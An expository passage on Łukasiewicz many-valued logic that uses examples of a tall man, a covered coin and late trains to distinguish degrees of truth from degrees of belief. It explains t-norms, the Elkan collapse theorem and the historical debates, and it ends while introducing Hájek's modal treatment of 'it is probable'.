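# Łukasiewicz Logic and Graded Belief: Degrees of Belief as Truth Degrees of Modal Statements

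## What are degrees of truth and degrees of belief?

In Łukasiewicz logic, a statement can be wholly true, wholly false or true to some degree in between. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz introduced a three-valued version in 1920, when he was considering whether statements about the future, such as "There will be a sea battle tomorrow", are already true today. In 1930 he and Alfred Tarski published an infinite-valued version, in which the degree can be any real number from 0 to 1. Probability theory also uses numbers from 0 to 1, but to measure how strongly someone believes a proposition. Since the mid-1990s, logicians including Petr Hájek in Prague and Lluís Godo and Francesc Esteva in Barcelona have used Łukasiewicz's logic to reason about degrees of belief. Their method depends on distinguishing degrees of truth from degrees of belief.

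### A tall man and a covered coin

Anton is 179 cm tall. Everybody in the room has seen the tape measure and nobody doubts the figure. Is he tall? Many people would answer "sort of", and their hesitation has nothing to do with missing information, since a second measurement to the nearest millimetre would leave them just as hesitant. The word "tall" has no sharp lower limit, and Anton stands in the zone where it partly applies. One way to express this is to give the statement "Anton is tall" a truth degree, say 0.7. A simple scale that yields this number starts at 0 for a man of 165 cm, climbs evenly, and reaches 1 at 185 cm. (The end points are a choice. A basketball coach would put them higher.)

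Suppose someone tosses a bent coin that has landed heads in about seven out of ten tosses, then covers it with a cup. The statement "The coin shows heads" is already wholly true or wholly false. Berta doesn't know which, and believes it to degree 0.7. When she lifts the cup, her degree of belief becomes 1 or 0. A friend who glimpsed the coin already believed the statement to degree 1 or 0. Neither was mistaken, because a degree of belief depends on the information a person has. Anton's 0.7 depends instead on his height and on what "tall" means, and learning more wouldn't turn it into 1 or 0.

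Philosophers call the feature of "tall" vagueness and Berta's condition uncertainty. Hájek, Godo and Esteva make the same distinction in *Fuzzy logic and probability* (1995, online 2013). They say that fuzzy logic, the family of logics that work with truth degrees, deals with propositions that may be more or less true, while probability measures belief in propositions that are either true or false. They add that if "uncertainty" is reserved for degrees of belief, fuzzy logic is not about uncertainty. Flaminio, Godo and Marchioni point out a logical difference in *Reasoning about uncertainty of fuzzy events*. The truth degree of a compound statement depends only on the truth degrees of its parts, but the degree of belief in it need not depend only on the degrees of belief in its parts.

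A truth degree such as 0.7 for "Anton is tall" could be the share of speakers who accept the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* describes this model and credits it to Jonathan Lawry. Suppose that seven speakers in ten call Anton tall, and six in ten call Boris tall, who is 177 cm. Anyone lenient enough to call Boris tall also calls Anton tall, so six in ten accept both sentences, which is the smaller of the two shares. In general the shares behave like probabilities. But if each speaker has a fixed level of scepticism, and some natural conditions keep the speaker's verdicts on compounds in line with it, the share is the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or" and 1 − x for "not".

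Some philosophers and linguists deny that Anton and the coin differ in kind. They hold that vagueness is a sort of ignorance. On their view, "tall" has a sharp limit that nobody knows, and 0.7 is the probability that it lies at or below 179 cm. The two views give different values to the sentence "Anton is tall or Anton is not tall". If there is a hidden limit, Anton is on one side of it and the sentence has truth degree 1. If truth comes in degrees and "or" takes the larger value, the sentence gets 0.7. People's intuitions about such sentences are unsteady, and measuring Anton more precisely won't settle the matter. Hájek, Godo and Esteva can leave the dispute over "tall" open because the propositions whose probability they study are either true or false, like the one about the covered coin, and the only vague word their system needs is "probable".

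### Propositions, evaluations and probabilities

A proposition is what a declarative sentence states. A *two-valued*, or *crisp*, proposition is either true or false. A *vague* proposition can also be partly true. Letters such as p and q stand for simple propositions, and connectives such as ¬ ("not") and → ("if … then") build longer formulas from them. The Greek letters φ and ψ stand for any formula.

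An *evaluation* gives every letter a truth degree and then works out the value of every formula by fixed rules, the truth functions. Classical logic allows only the values 0 and 1, and its truth functions are the familiar truth tables. Łukasiewicz logic allows every number in [0,1], the interval from 0 to 1, and starts from two rules:

- ¬x = 1 − x
- x → y = min(1, 1 − x + y)

Here x and y are the values of the parts, and the same symbol denotes both a connective and its truth function. Logics like this are *truth-functional*, meaning that the value of a compound depends only on the values of its parts. Hájek and colleagues note that truth degrees can be treated this way but need not be. Doing so is a disputable choice about how to model vague language.

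The Łukasiewicz rules agree with the classical truth tables on the values 0 and 1, so every classical evaluation is also a Łukasiewicz evaluation. Two formulas with the same value under every Łukasiewicz evaluation are therefore classically equivalent, but classically equivalent formulas can have different values in Łukasiewicz logic. For example, p and ¬p → p are classically equivalent, but if p has the value 0.6, then ¬p has the value 0.4 and ¬p → p has the value 1. Hájek and colleagues attribute some well-known misunderstandings about fuzzy logic to people overlooking this difference.

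Probability, by contrast, respects classical equivalence. A *finitely additive probability on formulas* is a function P that takes each formula φ to a number P(φ) from 0 to 1 and meets these conditions:

- If φ and ψ are classically equivalent, then P(φ) = P(ψ).
- P(true) = 1 and P(false) = 0, where "true" is a formula such as p → p and "false" is its negation.
- If φ and ψ exclude each other, meaning that "φ and ψ" is classically equivalent to "false", then the probability of "φ or ψ" is P(φ) + P(ψ).

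The usual laws of probability follow. A formula and its negation exclude each other, and "φ or not φ" is classically true, so P(φ) + P(¬φ) = 1. If ψ follows classically from φ, then ψ is equivalent to "φ, or ψ and not φ". These two cases exclude each other, so P(ψ) is at least P(φ). When φ and ψ can hold together, P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) − P(φ and ψ). The word "finitely" distinguishes P from measures that can also add up infinitely many exclusive cases, which formulas never require because they have finite length.

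Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár (2025), in *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics*, recall that when there are finitely many events, the probabilities of the smallest ones determine all the others. Let p be "The Vienna train is late" and q "The Brno train is late". The smallest events are then the four complete descriptions of the morning. Berta gives 0.5 to both trains being late, 0.2 to only the Vienna train being late, 0.1 to only the Brno train being late and 0.2 to neither. The probability P of a formula is the sum of the weights of the descriptions that make it true. So P(p) = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and P(q) = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, while "at least one is late" gets 0.8. The 0.5 for "both" cannot be calculated from P(p) and P(q) alone.

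### T-norms and the implications they determine

For vague statements, we do want to calculate the value of "both" from the values of the parts. Joseph Goguen's early version of fuzzy logic used the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or" and 1 − x for "not", so "Anton is tall and Boris is tall" has the value min(0.7, 0.6) = 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this framework too poor for much of what people do with vague statements. The reason it gives for a further "and" is that using a partly true assumption twice may lead to a less true conclusion than using it once. The minimum doesn't reflect the second use, since the minimum of 0.7 and 0.7 is still 0.7.

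Logicians therefore allow a whole class of operations for "and". A *t-norm* (short for triangular norm) is an operation ∗ on [0,1] that

- gives the same result in either order, x ∗ y = y ∗ x;
- gives the same result however one brackets three or more values;
- never goes down when one of its inputs goes up;
- has 1 as neutral element, x ∗ 1 = x.

Under these conditions, x ∗ y is at most x ∗ 1 = x because y is at most 1, and likewise it is at most y. No t-norm can therefore exceed the minimum, so a conjunction is never truer than its weaker part. On 0 and 1, every t-norm reduces to the classical "and".

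A t-norm also settles what "if … then" should mean. The *residuum* of ∗ is the operation ⇒ for which x ⇒ y is the largest z with x ∗ z ≤ y. Think of someone who accepts φ to degree x and "if φ then ψ" to degree z, and who combines the two by ∗ to reach a conclusion about ψ. The residuum is the highest degree the conditional can have without pushing the conclusion above the degree ψ really has. (Such a largest z always exists if ∗ is left-continuous, which means that its value never jumps as an input rises towards a point from below.)

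For the Łukasiewicz t-norm, max(0, x + y − 1), the condition x + z − 1 ≤ y means z ≤ 1 − x + y. Since z cannot exceed 1, x ⇒ y = min(1, 1 − x + y), which is the → of Łukasiewicz logic. The same method gives the residua of the other two standard t-norms, the ordinary product and the minimum, which is also named after the logician Kurt Gödel. Every continuous t-norm is pieced together from these three. The table uses Anton's 0.7 for x and Boris's 0.6 for y.

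| T-norm | x ∗ y | x ⇒ y if x > y | 0.7 ∗ 0.6 | 0.7 ⇒ 0.6 | 0.7 ⇒ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | 1 − x + y | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| product | x · y | y / x | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Gödel | min(x, y) | y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

If x ≤ y, all three residua equal 1, as does the residuum of any other left-continuous t-norm, because x ∗ 1 = x ≤ y and so z can be 1. If x > y, z cannot be 1. An implication therefore has the value 1 exactly when its if-part is at most as true as its then-part.

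The last column of the table shows the negation that each t-norm determines, since "not φ" amounts to "if φ, then something wholly false". With the product or the minimum, "Anton is not tall" is wholly false even though "Anton is tall" is only true to degree 0.7. Only the Łukasiewicz t-norm makes "Anton is not tall" true to degree 0.3, in line with the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

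The sorites paradox, an old puzzle about vagueness, shows the difference between the three. Suppose 201 men stand in a line, the first 185 cm tall and each of the others a millimetre shorter than the man before him, so that the last is 165 cm. The first man is tall, and it seems right that if any man in the line is tall, so is the next. Applying this 200 times leads to the conclusion that the last man is tall. If the degree of truth of "He is tall" rises linearly from 0 at 165 cm to 1 at 185 cm, it falls by 0.005 at each step, so the Łukasiewicz implication gives each of the 200 conditionals the value 0.995. This fits the feeling that they are nearly true. The Łukasiewicz t-norm adds up the losses, so after 200 steps it guarantees only that "The last man is tall" has a value of at least 1 − 200 · 0.005 = 0. Every statement meets that bound, so the paradoxical conclusion no longer follows.

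If we keep the rating of 0.995 for each conditional but combine premises by the minimum, the last man must be tall to at least degree 0.995. With the product, the lower bound is 0.995 to the power 200, about 0.37. A defender of either t-norm will reply that the conditionals don't all deserve 0.995, which is correct by that t-norm's own residuum. But at the last step, where the degree of tallness falls from 0.005 to 0 over a single millimetre, both residua make "if this man is tall, the next one is" wholly false. Both implications are discontinuous there. Łukasiewicz logic is the only logic built on a t-norm in which all the connectives, including implication, are continuous.

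### The Łukasiewicz connectives

Negation and implication are enough to define the other usual connectives. *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, 2024) gives the full set of truth functions. *The logical content of triangular bases of fuzzy sets* (Codara, D'Antona and Marra, 2012) lists almost the same ones, without Δ. The values below are again for x = 0.7 and y = 0.6.

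| Connective | Name | Truth function | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬φ | negation | 1 − x | basic | 0.3 |
| φ → ψ | implication | min(1, 1 − x + y) | basic | 0.9 |
| φ ⊙ ψ | strong conjunction | max(0, x + y − 1) | ¬(φ → ¬ψ) | 0.3 |
| φ ∧ ψ | weak conjunction | min(x, y) | ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ) | 0.6 |
| φ ⊕ ψ | strong disjunction | min(1, x + y) | ¬φ → ψ | 1 |
| φ ∨ ψ | weak disjunction | max(x, y) | (φ → ψ) → ψ | 0.7 |
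| φ ⊖ ψ | truncated difference | max(0, x − y) | ¬(φ → ψ) | 0.1 |
| φ ↔ ψ | equivalence | 1 − \|x − y\| | (φ → ψ) ∧ (ψ → φ) | 0.9 |
| Δφ | delta | 1 if x = 1, otherwise 0 | added | 0 |

Weak disjunction, defined as (φ → ψ) → ψ, takes the larger of the two truth values. For example, if φ has value 0.7 and ψ has value 0.6, then φ → ψ has value 0.9, and 0.9 → 0.6 is 0.7. In general, let x and y be the values of φ and ψ. If x ≤ y, the inner implication is 1 and the outer one is y. If x > y, the inner implication is 1 − x + y, and the outer one is 1 − (1 − x + y) + y = x.

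Strong conjunction, often written &, adds up how far each statement falls short of full truth. If "Anton is tall" is true to degree 0.7 and "Boris is tall" to degree 0.6, the shortfalls are 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 0.7, so the strong conjunction is true to degree 0.3. Weak conjunction counts only the larger shortfall, which gives 0.6. Strong disjunction (⊕) adds the degrees of truth themselves and caps the sum at 1. This is a strange reading of the English "or", since it makes "Anton is tall or Boris is tall" wholly true when neither man is clearly tall, but it is very useful as arithmetic. The cap loses information, since 0.7 ⊕ 0.6 and 0.9 ⊕ 0.8 both equal 1. Truncated difference (⊖) subtracts one degree from another and replaces any negative result with 0, so 0.6 ⊖ 0.7 is 0.

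With the strong connectives, repeating a formula can also change its truth degree. Codara and colleagues point out that neither φ ⊕ φ nor φ ⊙ φ is equivalent to φ. If φ has degree 0.7, then φ ⊕ φ has degree 1 and φ ⊙ φ has degree 0.4. Repetition makes no difference with weak conjunction and weak disjunction, as in classical logic.

Łukasiewicz logic suits probability because it can express these sums and differences, and the central law of probability is an addition. Bílková and colleagues choose it because it can define addition and subtraction on [0,1], with results cut off at 0 and 1. Robert McNaughton proved in 1951 that its formulas express exactly the continuous functions that can be pieced together from linear parts with integer coefficients. So no formula expresses the product x · y or half of x.

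McNaughton's theorem also explains why Δ has to be added separately. Every function that can be built from ¬ and → is continuous, but Δ has the value 0 for every x below 1 and jumps to 1 at x = 1. Flaminio and colleagues call it Baaz's delta, after the logician Matthias Baaz. Δ turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no matter. The implication "if Anton is tall, then Boris is tall" has the value 0.9 because "Boris is tall" is slightly less true than "Anton is tall", so its Δ has the value 0. The reverse implication has the value 1, and so does its Δ. The formula Δ(φ → ψ) therefore has the value 1 if ψ is at least as true as φ, and 0 otherwise.

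### When "φ or not φ" is not wholly true

A formula is *valid* in Łukasiewicz logic if it has the value 1 under every evaluation. These include the classical evaluations, so every formula valid in Łukasiewicz logic is also classically valid. The converse does not hold. The most famous example is the law of excluded middle, though whether it fails in Łukasiewicz logic depends on which "or" one means.

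With weak disjunction, φ ∨ ¬φ has the value max(x, 1 − x). For Anton this is max(0.7, 0.3) = 0.7. The value falls to 0.5 when x = 0.5 and reaches 1 only when φ is wholly true or wholly false. With strong disjunction, φ ⊕ ¬φ has the value min(1, x + 1 − x), which is always 1 because the values of φ and ¬φ add up to 1. *Complexity of Abduction in Łukasiewicz Logic* (2025) uses p ⊕ ¬p as its abbreviation for "true". Similarly, "tall and not tall" has the value 0.3 for Anton with weak conjunction but is always 0 with strong conjunction, so p ⊙ ¬p can stand for "false".

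How far is Łukasiewicz logic from classical logic, then? Codara and colleagues present it with modus ponens (from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ) as the only rule, and with five axiom schemes:

- ⊥ → α, where ⊥ is a formula that always has the value 0
- α → (β → α)
- (α → β) → ((β → γ) → (α → γ))
- ((α → β) → β) → ((β → α) → α)
- (¬α → ¬β) → (β → α)

The fourth is that the order of a weak disjunction doesn't matter. All five are classical principles, and adding α ∨ ¬α as a sixth gives classical logic. The formulas provable from the five are exactly the valid ones, a completeness theorem that was hard to prove. A formula ψ follows from a set of assumptions if ψ has the value 1 whenever all of them do, but when the set is infinite, ψ can follow from the assumptions without being provable from them.

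Because x → y equals 1 exactly when x ≤ y, the formula φ → ψ is valid exactly when ψ is at least as true as φ under every evaluation. For example, (φ ⊙ ψ) → (φ ∧ ψ) is valid because max(0, x + y − 1) never exceeds min(x, y). The reverse implication is not valid, because Anton's and Boris's values give 0.6 → 0.3 = 0.7. When the value of x → y is below 1, subtracting it from 1 gives x ⊖ y, the amount by which the truth degree drops from x to y.

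Berta's 0.7 degree of belief that the covered coin shows heads cannot be the truth degree of "The coin shows heads", which is 0 or 1. Also, no truth function could compute her beliefs in compound propositions from her beliefs in their parts. Hájek and colleagues therefore keep the proposition φ two-valued and assign the degree of belief to the modal statement Pφ, "φ is probable", whose truth degree is the probability of φ. Łukasiewicz connectives then combine these belief claims, while the laws of probability apply to the two-valued propositions inside them.

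## Why can the degree of belief in a proposition not be its own truth degree?

Letting the truth degree of φ be the probability of φ may seem simpler than going through the statement "φ is probable". Logicians tried this first, and Łukasiewicz made an early attempt.

### Fractional truth from 1913 to 1935

In 1913, seven years before he published his three-valued logic, Łukasiewicz proposed a theory that assigns probabilities to sentences rather than events. It dealt with open sentences, which contain a variable and are neither true nor false until the variable has a value. As Malinowski explains in *Logical Many-Valuedness versus Probability* (2000), Łukasiewicz assigned each open sentence the fraction of the variable's permitted values that make it true. The sentence x² − 1 = 0 gets 1/2 if x may be −1 or 0, and 2/3 if x may be −1, 0 or 1. The fraction depends on which values are permitted,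 and there must be finitely many of them.

Even these fractions are not truth-functional. Suppose x is either −1 or 0, so "x = −1" and "x = 0" each have the value 1/2. Then "x = −1 or x = 0" has the value 1 because it holds for every permitted x, but "x = −1 or x = −1" has the value 1/2.

Łukasiewicz's truth tables of 1920 grew out of his doubts about statements on the future. If "I shall be in Warsaw at noon on 21 December of next year" were already true or false when he said it, he argued, the visit would already be either necessary or impossible. He gave such sentences the value 1/2, which he at first read as "possibility". Dubois (2010), in *Degrees of Truth, Ill-Known Sets and Contradiction*, cites this reading as an early confusion of truth with belief, because "possible" describes what someone's information leaves open.

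In the 1930s the Polish philosopher Zygmunt Zawirski and the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach tried to build a many-valued logic whose truth values were probabilities. They assumed a function Pr on propositions that obeys the usual laws of probability, including the law that logically equivalent propositions get the same value. Malinowski shows why no truth table for "or" can give these values. Let p be "The coin shows heads" for a fair coin, so that Pr(p) = Pr(¬p) = 1/2. Since "p or ¬p" has the value 1, the table must contain the entry "1/2 or 1/2 = 1". But "p or p" is equivalent to p and has the value 1/2, so the same entry would have to be 1/2.

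Nothing depends on the coin being fair. In Berta's beliefs about the trains, "only the Vienna train is late" and "neither train is late" each have probability 0.2. One or the other holds exactly when the Brno train is on time, which has probability 0.4. The table would need 0.4 for "0.2 or 0.2", and also 0.2, because either proposition could stand on both sides of the "or". (Robin Giles later did connect Łukasiewicz's connectives with subjective probability, through a betting game in which the value of a compound reflects what its speaker risks by asserting it.)

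Cohen (1994), in *Logic*, presents a paper in which Zawirski recalls two objections to the proposal that he and Reichenbach had taken to the International Congress of Philosophy in Prague. The first was that "and" and "or" have single-valued tables in logic but not in probability theory. The second was that a new logic is unnecessary if two-valued logic can accommodate probability, and this objection could also be raised against the modal approach.

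*The Sessions on Induction and Probability at the 1935 Paris Congress* (Galavotti, 2018) describes how Reichenbach got round the missing table by attaching truth to single statements and probability to whole sequences of them, such as "Toss 1 shows heads", "Toss 2 shows heads" and so on. The probability is the limit that the share of true statements approaches as the sequence goes on. Two sequences can be joined by "or" place by place, with the ordinary truth table at every place. The share of true statements in the joint sequence then depends on how often both sequences have a true statement at the same place, which their separate frequencies don't determine. Reichenbach's tables for probabilities are a sound way of calculating, but they aren't truth-functional, because they take a third number besides the two probabilities, the probability of one statement given the other.

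At the Paris congress of 1935, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson argued that probability theory isn't a generalisation of the logic of statements in any sense of "generalisation". Zawirski presented a revised position there, partly in response to her earlier criticism. Moritz Schlick, the founder of the Vienna Circle, denied that probability is "a mean between truth and falsity". He argued that if truth were the upper end of the probability scale, nobody could call the same proposition both true and probable without contradiction. Suppose Berta's coin does show heads under the cup. Then "The coin shows heads" is true, and this doesn't conflict with her believing it to degree 0.7. But if 0.7 were the proposition's truth degree, the proposition would have two truth degrees at once, 1 and 0.7.

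### A proof that only 0 and 1 remain

Malinowski's argument needs two propositions that happen to have the same probability. A slightly longer argument applies to any degree of belief strictly between 0 and 1. Let b(φ) be somebody's degree of belief in a two-valued proposition φ, and assume the following:

- Classically equivalent propositions get the same degree of belief, with b(true) = 1 and b(false) = 0.
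- The degree of belief in "φ and ψ" depends only on b(φ) and b(ψ). There is, in other words, a fixed function F such that b(φ and ψ) = F(b(φ), b(ψ)) for all φ and ψ.
- F never goes down when one of its inputs goes up.
- b(¬φ) = 1 − b(φ).

Write x for b(φ). Since "φ and φ" is equivalent to φ, we have F(x, x) = x. Since "φ and ¬φ" is equivalent to "false", we have F(x, 1 − x) = 0. Now suppose that x is at most 1/2. Then 1 − x is at least x, and because F never goes down when an input goes up,

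0 = F(x, 1 − x) ≥ F(x, x) = x.

So x = 0. If x is greater than 1/2, then ¬φ has a degree below 1/2, which must be 0 by the same argument, so x = 1. If Berta believed φ to degree 0.3, for example, F would have to give 0.3 for the inputs 0.3 and 0.3, and 0 for the inputs 0.3 and 0.7.

The only beliefs that satisfy all four assumptions are those of a person who, for every φ, is certain of either φ or ¬φ. Such a person's degrees of belief are an assignment of the two classical truth values.

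The same result holds for every rule that computes belief in ¬φ from belief in φ, not only for 1 − x. Suppose b(φ) = x and b(¬φ) = n(x) for some function n. If x ≤ n(x), the comparison above again gives x = 0. If n(x) < x, the same comparison applied to ¬φ gives n(x) = 0. Because ¬¬φ is equivalent to φ, x = n(n(x)) = n(0), and n(0) = 1 because "not false" is equivalent to "true".

The assumption that F never goes down is essential. Suppose Berta has beliefs only about a single toss of her bent coin: 0.7 for heads, 0.3 for not-heads, 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Then there is a table for "and" on these four numbers that is always right, with 0.3 for "0.3 and 0.3" and 0 for "0.3 and 0.7". It works because each number belongs to only one proposition. If she also has beliefs about a second, independent coin with the same bend, the table fails, because she should believe that neither coin shows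 heads to degree 0.09, and the table gives 0.3.

### Giving up classical equivalence

Łukasiewicz logic can allow every value from 0 to 1 because it doesn't meet the proof's assumption of classical equivalence, though it meets all the others. Each t-norm fails at least one of the two equivalences about "and" that the proof uses. The values in brackets are for x = 0.7.

| Reading of "and" | φ and φ | φ and ¬φ |
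|---|---|---|
| what classical equivalence requires | x (0.7) | 0 |
| weak conjunction | x (0.7) | min(x, 1 − x) (0.3) |
| strong conjunction | max(0, 2x − 1) (0.4) | 0 |
| product | x² (0.49) | x(1 − x) (0.21) |

With negation defined as 1 − x, no t-norm makes "φ and φ" equivalent to φ and also makes "φ and ¬φ" always false. If x ∗ x = x for every x, then for x ≤ y we get x = x ∗ x ≤ x ∗ y ≤ x ∗ 1 = x, so ∗ is the minimum, and the minimum gives "φ and ¬φ" a positive value whenever φ is partly true. Łukasiewicz logic has both equivalences, but the first holds for its weak conjunction (the minimum) and the second for its strong conjunction (the Łukasiewicz t-norm).

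The same division explains the clash over "1/2 or 1/2". Strong disjunction (⊕) gives 1 and weak disjunction (∨) gives 1/2, while probability requires 1 for "p or ¬p" and 1/2 for "p or p". Using ⊕ in the first case and ∨ in the second would not save the direct identification of degrees of belief with truth degrees, because the choice depends on how the two propositions are related, and a truth function depends only on their values. In many cases neither connective gives the right value. Berta believes to degree 0.7 that one train is late, to degree 0.6 that the other is, and to degree 0.8 that at least one is, but 0.7 ∨ 0.6 = 0.7 and 0.7 ⊕ 0.6 = 1.

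Losing classical equivalence is tolerable for vague propositions, and some people would welcome it, since Anton may be a bit tall and a bit not tall. But the proposition that the coin shows heads can only be true or false. Dubois points out that for any such proposition p, anyone can predict that "p and ¬p" is false and "p or ¬p" is true, even with no information about p. Berta knows without lifting the cup that the coin isn't showing both heads and not-heads.

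The collapse proof uses only two classical equivalences, that of "φ and φ" with φ and that of "φ and ¬φ" with "false". Real people often believe equivalent propositions to different degrees because they haven't noticed the equivalence, and they can hardly be expected to notice it in complicated formulas. This is a fair objection to probability as a description of human belief, but it does little damage to the proof, because a person who fails to see these two equivalences has probably misunderstood "and" or "not".

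### Elkan's theorem

In 1993 the computer scientist Charles Elkan announced a collapse of this kind as a result about fuzzy logic itself. The fuller version of the argument, Elkan (1994), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, starts from the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or", 1 − x for "not", and the postulate that logically equivalent assertions have the same truth degree. It needs only one classical equivalence, between

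¬(A ∧ ¬B) and B ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B),

which are two ways of writing "if A then B". Let A have degree 0.3 and B 0.4. Then ¬(A ∧ ¬B) has degree 1 − min(0.3, 0.6) = 0.7, and B ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B) has degree max(0.4, min(0.7, 0.6)) = 0.6. The two differ in the same way whenever A's degree is below B's and B's is below 0.5. Elkan runs through the other seven conditionals that one can form from A, B and their negations, and each rules out a further range of values. What remains is that B has either the same degree as A or 1 minus that degree.

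So all the assertions in the language have at most two truth degrees between them. The theorem alone allows these to be 0.3 and 0.7, but if any assertion is wholly false, they must be 0 and 1. Elkan also showed that rejecting the law of excluded middle isn't enough to prevent this collapse, because intuitionistic logic, which lacks that law, still has enough equivalences to cause it.

Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets answered Elkan in the same issue of the journal with *Partial Truth Is Not Uncertainty* (1994). They accept the rules for "and", "or" and "not" but reject the postulate about equivalence, which they say no serious author on fuzzy sets had ever held. The equivalence that Elkan uses is a disguised form of the excluded middle. In fuzzy logic, B ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B) has the same value as (¬A ∨ B) ∧ (B ∨ ¬B), which is the ordinary conditional joined by "and" to "B or not B". If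 A has degree 0 and B has degree 0.5, the two sides of the equivalence have degrees 1 and 0.5. They can differ because "B or not B" can have a degree below 1, just as "Anton is tall or Anton is not tall" can have degree 0.7.

This defence of fuzzy logic succeeds. Elkan himself called the postulate the most controversial of the four and granted that the collapse disappears if one admits only the equivalences that the minimum, the maximum and 1 − x generate, but he complained that these permit too little reasoning to be useful. A reviewer of *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* (2001) called Elkan's result almost obvious, though Bělohlávek and Klir still thought it worth clarifying with simple proofs in *On Elkan's theorems* (2007). The defence fails when the numbers are degrees of belief in two-valued propositions, because classical equivalence is then the right standard and the collapse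 does occur. Dubois and Prade (1994) argue in *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?* that Elkan's theorem does not refute fuzzy logic and that a fully truth-functional treatment of uncertainty is impossible.

Elkan's example of uncertain reasoning shows how easily degrees of belief and degrees of truth get mixed up. In it, a watermelon is a melon that is red inside and green outside. The evidence that a certain melon is red inside has strength 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. Taking the minimum gives 0.5 for "It is a watermelon". Elkan thinks the strength should be higher, since the two signs support each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets reply that a probability would not be higher either, because a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. They are right about the melon, but Elkan is still right, as they agree, that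 no fixed rule for "and" can be correct for uncertain evidence on every subject.

### Giving up truth-functionality

Probability keeps classical equivalence and drops the function F, but it still limits the values "and" can take. According to Elkan, if A has probability x and B has probability y, then the probability of "A and B" lies between max(0, x + y − 1) and min(x, y). These limits are the strong and the weak conjunction of x and y. For Berta's trains, at 0.7 and 0.6, the limits are 0.3 and 0.6. Her 0.5 for "both" lies between them, as does the 0.42 she would have if she thought the delays independent. Probability is still truth-functional for "not", because P(¬φ) is always 1 − P(φ). Some other measures of uncertainty are truth-functional for "or" or for "and" instead, but Dubois, Prade and Smets stress that no measure can be truth-functional for all three and still represent uncertainty.

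Dubois shows that the problem remains even if we record only whether Berta is certain of a proposition, writing 1 if she is and 0 if she isn't. Before she lifts the cup, "heads" and "not heads" both get 0, but "heads or not heads" gets 1 and "heads or heads" gets 0. The truth table for "or" would therefore need both 1 and 0 as its entry for "0 or 0". Adding a value for "unknown" doesn't help either, because "unknown or unknown" would have to be true for "heads or not heads" and unknown for "heads or heads".

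Hájek and colleagues mention a logic, published by Giangiacomo Gerla in 1994, in which the degree of a formula is its probability. Its possible interpretations are all the probabilities on formulas, and Gerla gave a complete system of deduction for it. One can therefore consistently identify degrees of belief with truth degrees if one gives up truth functions. But one then loses the connectives that made Łukasiewicz logic attractive for probability. Schlick's difficulty also remains, because "The coin shows heads" may have the degree 0.7 in Gerla's system, while the coin under the cup either shows heads or doesn't.

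### Truth belongs to the proposition, doubt to the person

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the subjective theory of probability, also spoke at the Paris congress, and his paper appeared in 1936. He held that a proposition is either true or false, and that the doubt of someone who doesn't know which is an attitude to the proposition, not a third truth value. He took probability to measure how strongly the person believes the proposition, and proposed to find this out from the bets the person would consider fair. Schlick disagreed with nearly all of this, insisting that probability statements are objective and have nothing to do with anyone's expectations, but he agreed that a probability is not a truth value.

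De Finetti's paper nevertheless contains a three-valued logic, which can cause confusion. It is a logic of conditional statements, and Galavotti quotes his example, "supposing that I miss the train, I shall leave by car". If he misses the train, the statement is true or false depending on whether he takes the car. If he catches the train, the statement is "null", which means that it has no truth value. Baratgin, in *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, compares this with a conditional bet, which lapses if the condition fails. "Null" has nothing to do with ignorance, because once de Finetti has caught the train, the statement is null even for someone who knows everything about his travels. Berta's doubt about the coin, by contrast, ends as soon as she looks.

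Dubois, Prade and Smets credit de Finetti with the distinction between truth and uncertainty, and complain that researchers in artificial intelligence had largely forgotten it by the 1990s. In *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics*, Dubois and Prade (2001) trace the controversies on the subject to the confusion of degrees of belief with degrees of truth. They argue that assuming belief is truth-functional leads at worst to the two classical truth values and at best to a calculus that can express very little.

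A statement *about* Berta's beliefs can still have a truth degree. "Berta is certain that the coin shows heads" is itself a proposition, and it can be false while "The coin shows heads" is true. Dubois observes that the two belong to different levels of language, and that the ordinary truth tables cause no problems at the upper level. "Berta is certain of heads or certain of not-heads" is false because both parts are false, while "Berta is certain of heads or not-heads" is true. In the first, "or" joins two statements about her beliefs. In the second, "or" is part of the proposition she believes, so her certainty doesn't have to be computed from a truth table.

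## How can the truth degree of “it is probable” be a degree of belief?

"It is probable that the coin shows heads" can be more or less true, because probability comes in degrees. Its truth degree can therefore be a person's degree of belief in heads, while "The coin shows heads" itself stays simply true or false. Hájek and Harmancová made this proposal in *Medical fuzzy expert systems and reasoning about beliefs* (1994), after studying computer programs that advised doctors.

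One of these programs, PNEUMON-IA, contained roughly this rule: if pneumonia caught outside hospital is "almost sure", a bacterial disease "possible" and the absence of aspiration "very possible", then enterobacteria are "quite possible". These phrases sound like degrees of belief, since a patient either has a bacterial disease or doesn't. Yet the program seemed to combine them as truth degrees in a nine-valued logic. Hájek and Harmancová wanted to know what could justify this calculation, though they didn't question the program's practical results.

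They tried two translations. The direct one treats the degree of a formula as a lower bound on the probability of the corresponding two-valued proposition. Suppose p has probability at least 0.7 and q at least 0.6. Łukasiewicz's axioms and modus ponens then give "p and q" at least 0.3, which is correct whatever the exact probabilities are, as is every other bound derived this way. But they wanted a stronger system, with names for the truth degrees, and in that system one can also derive 0.6 for the weak conjunction p ∧ q, even though the probability of both may be only 0.3.

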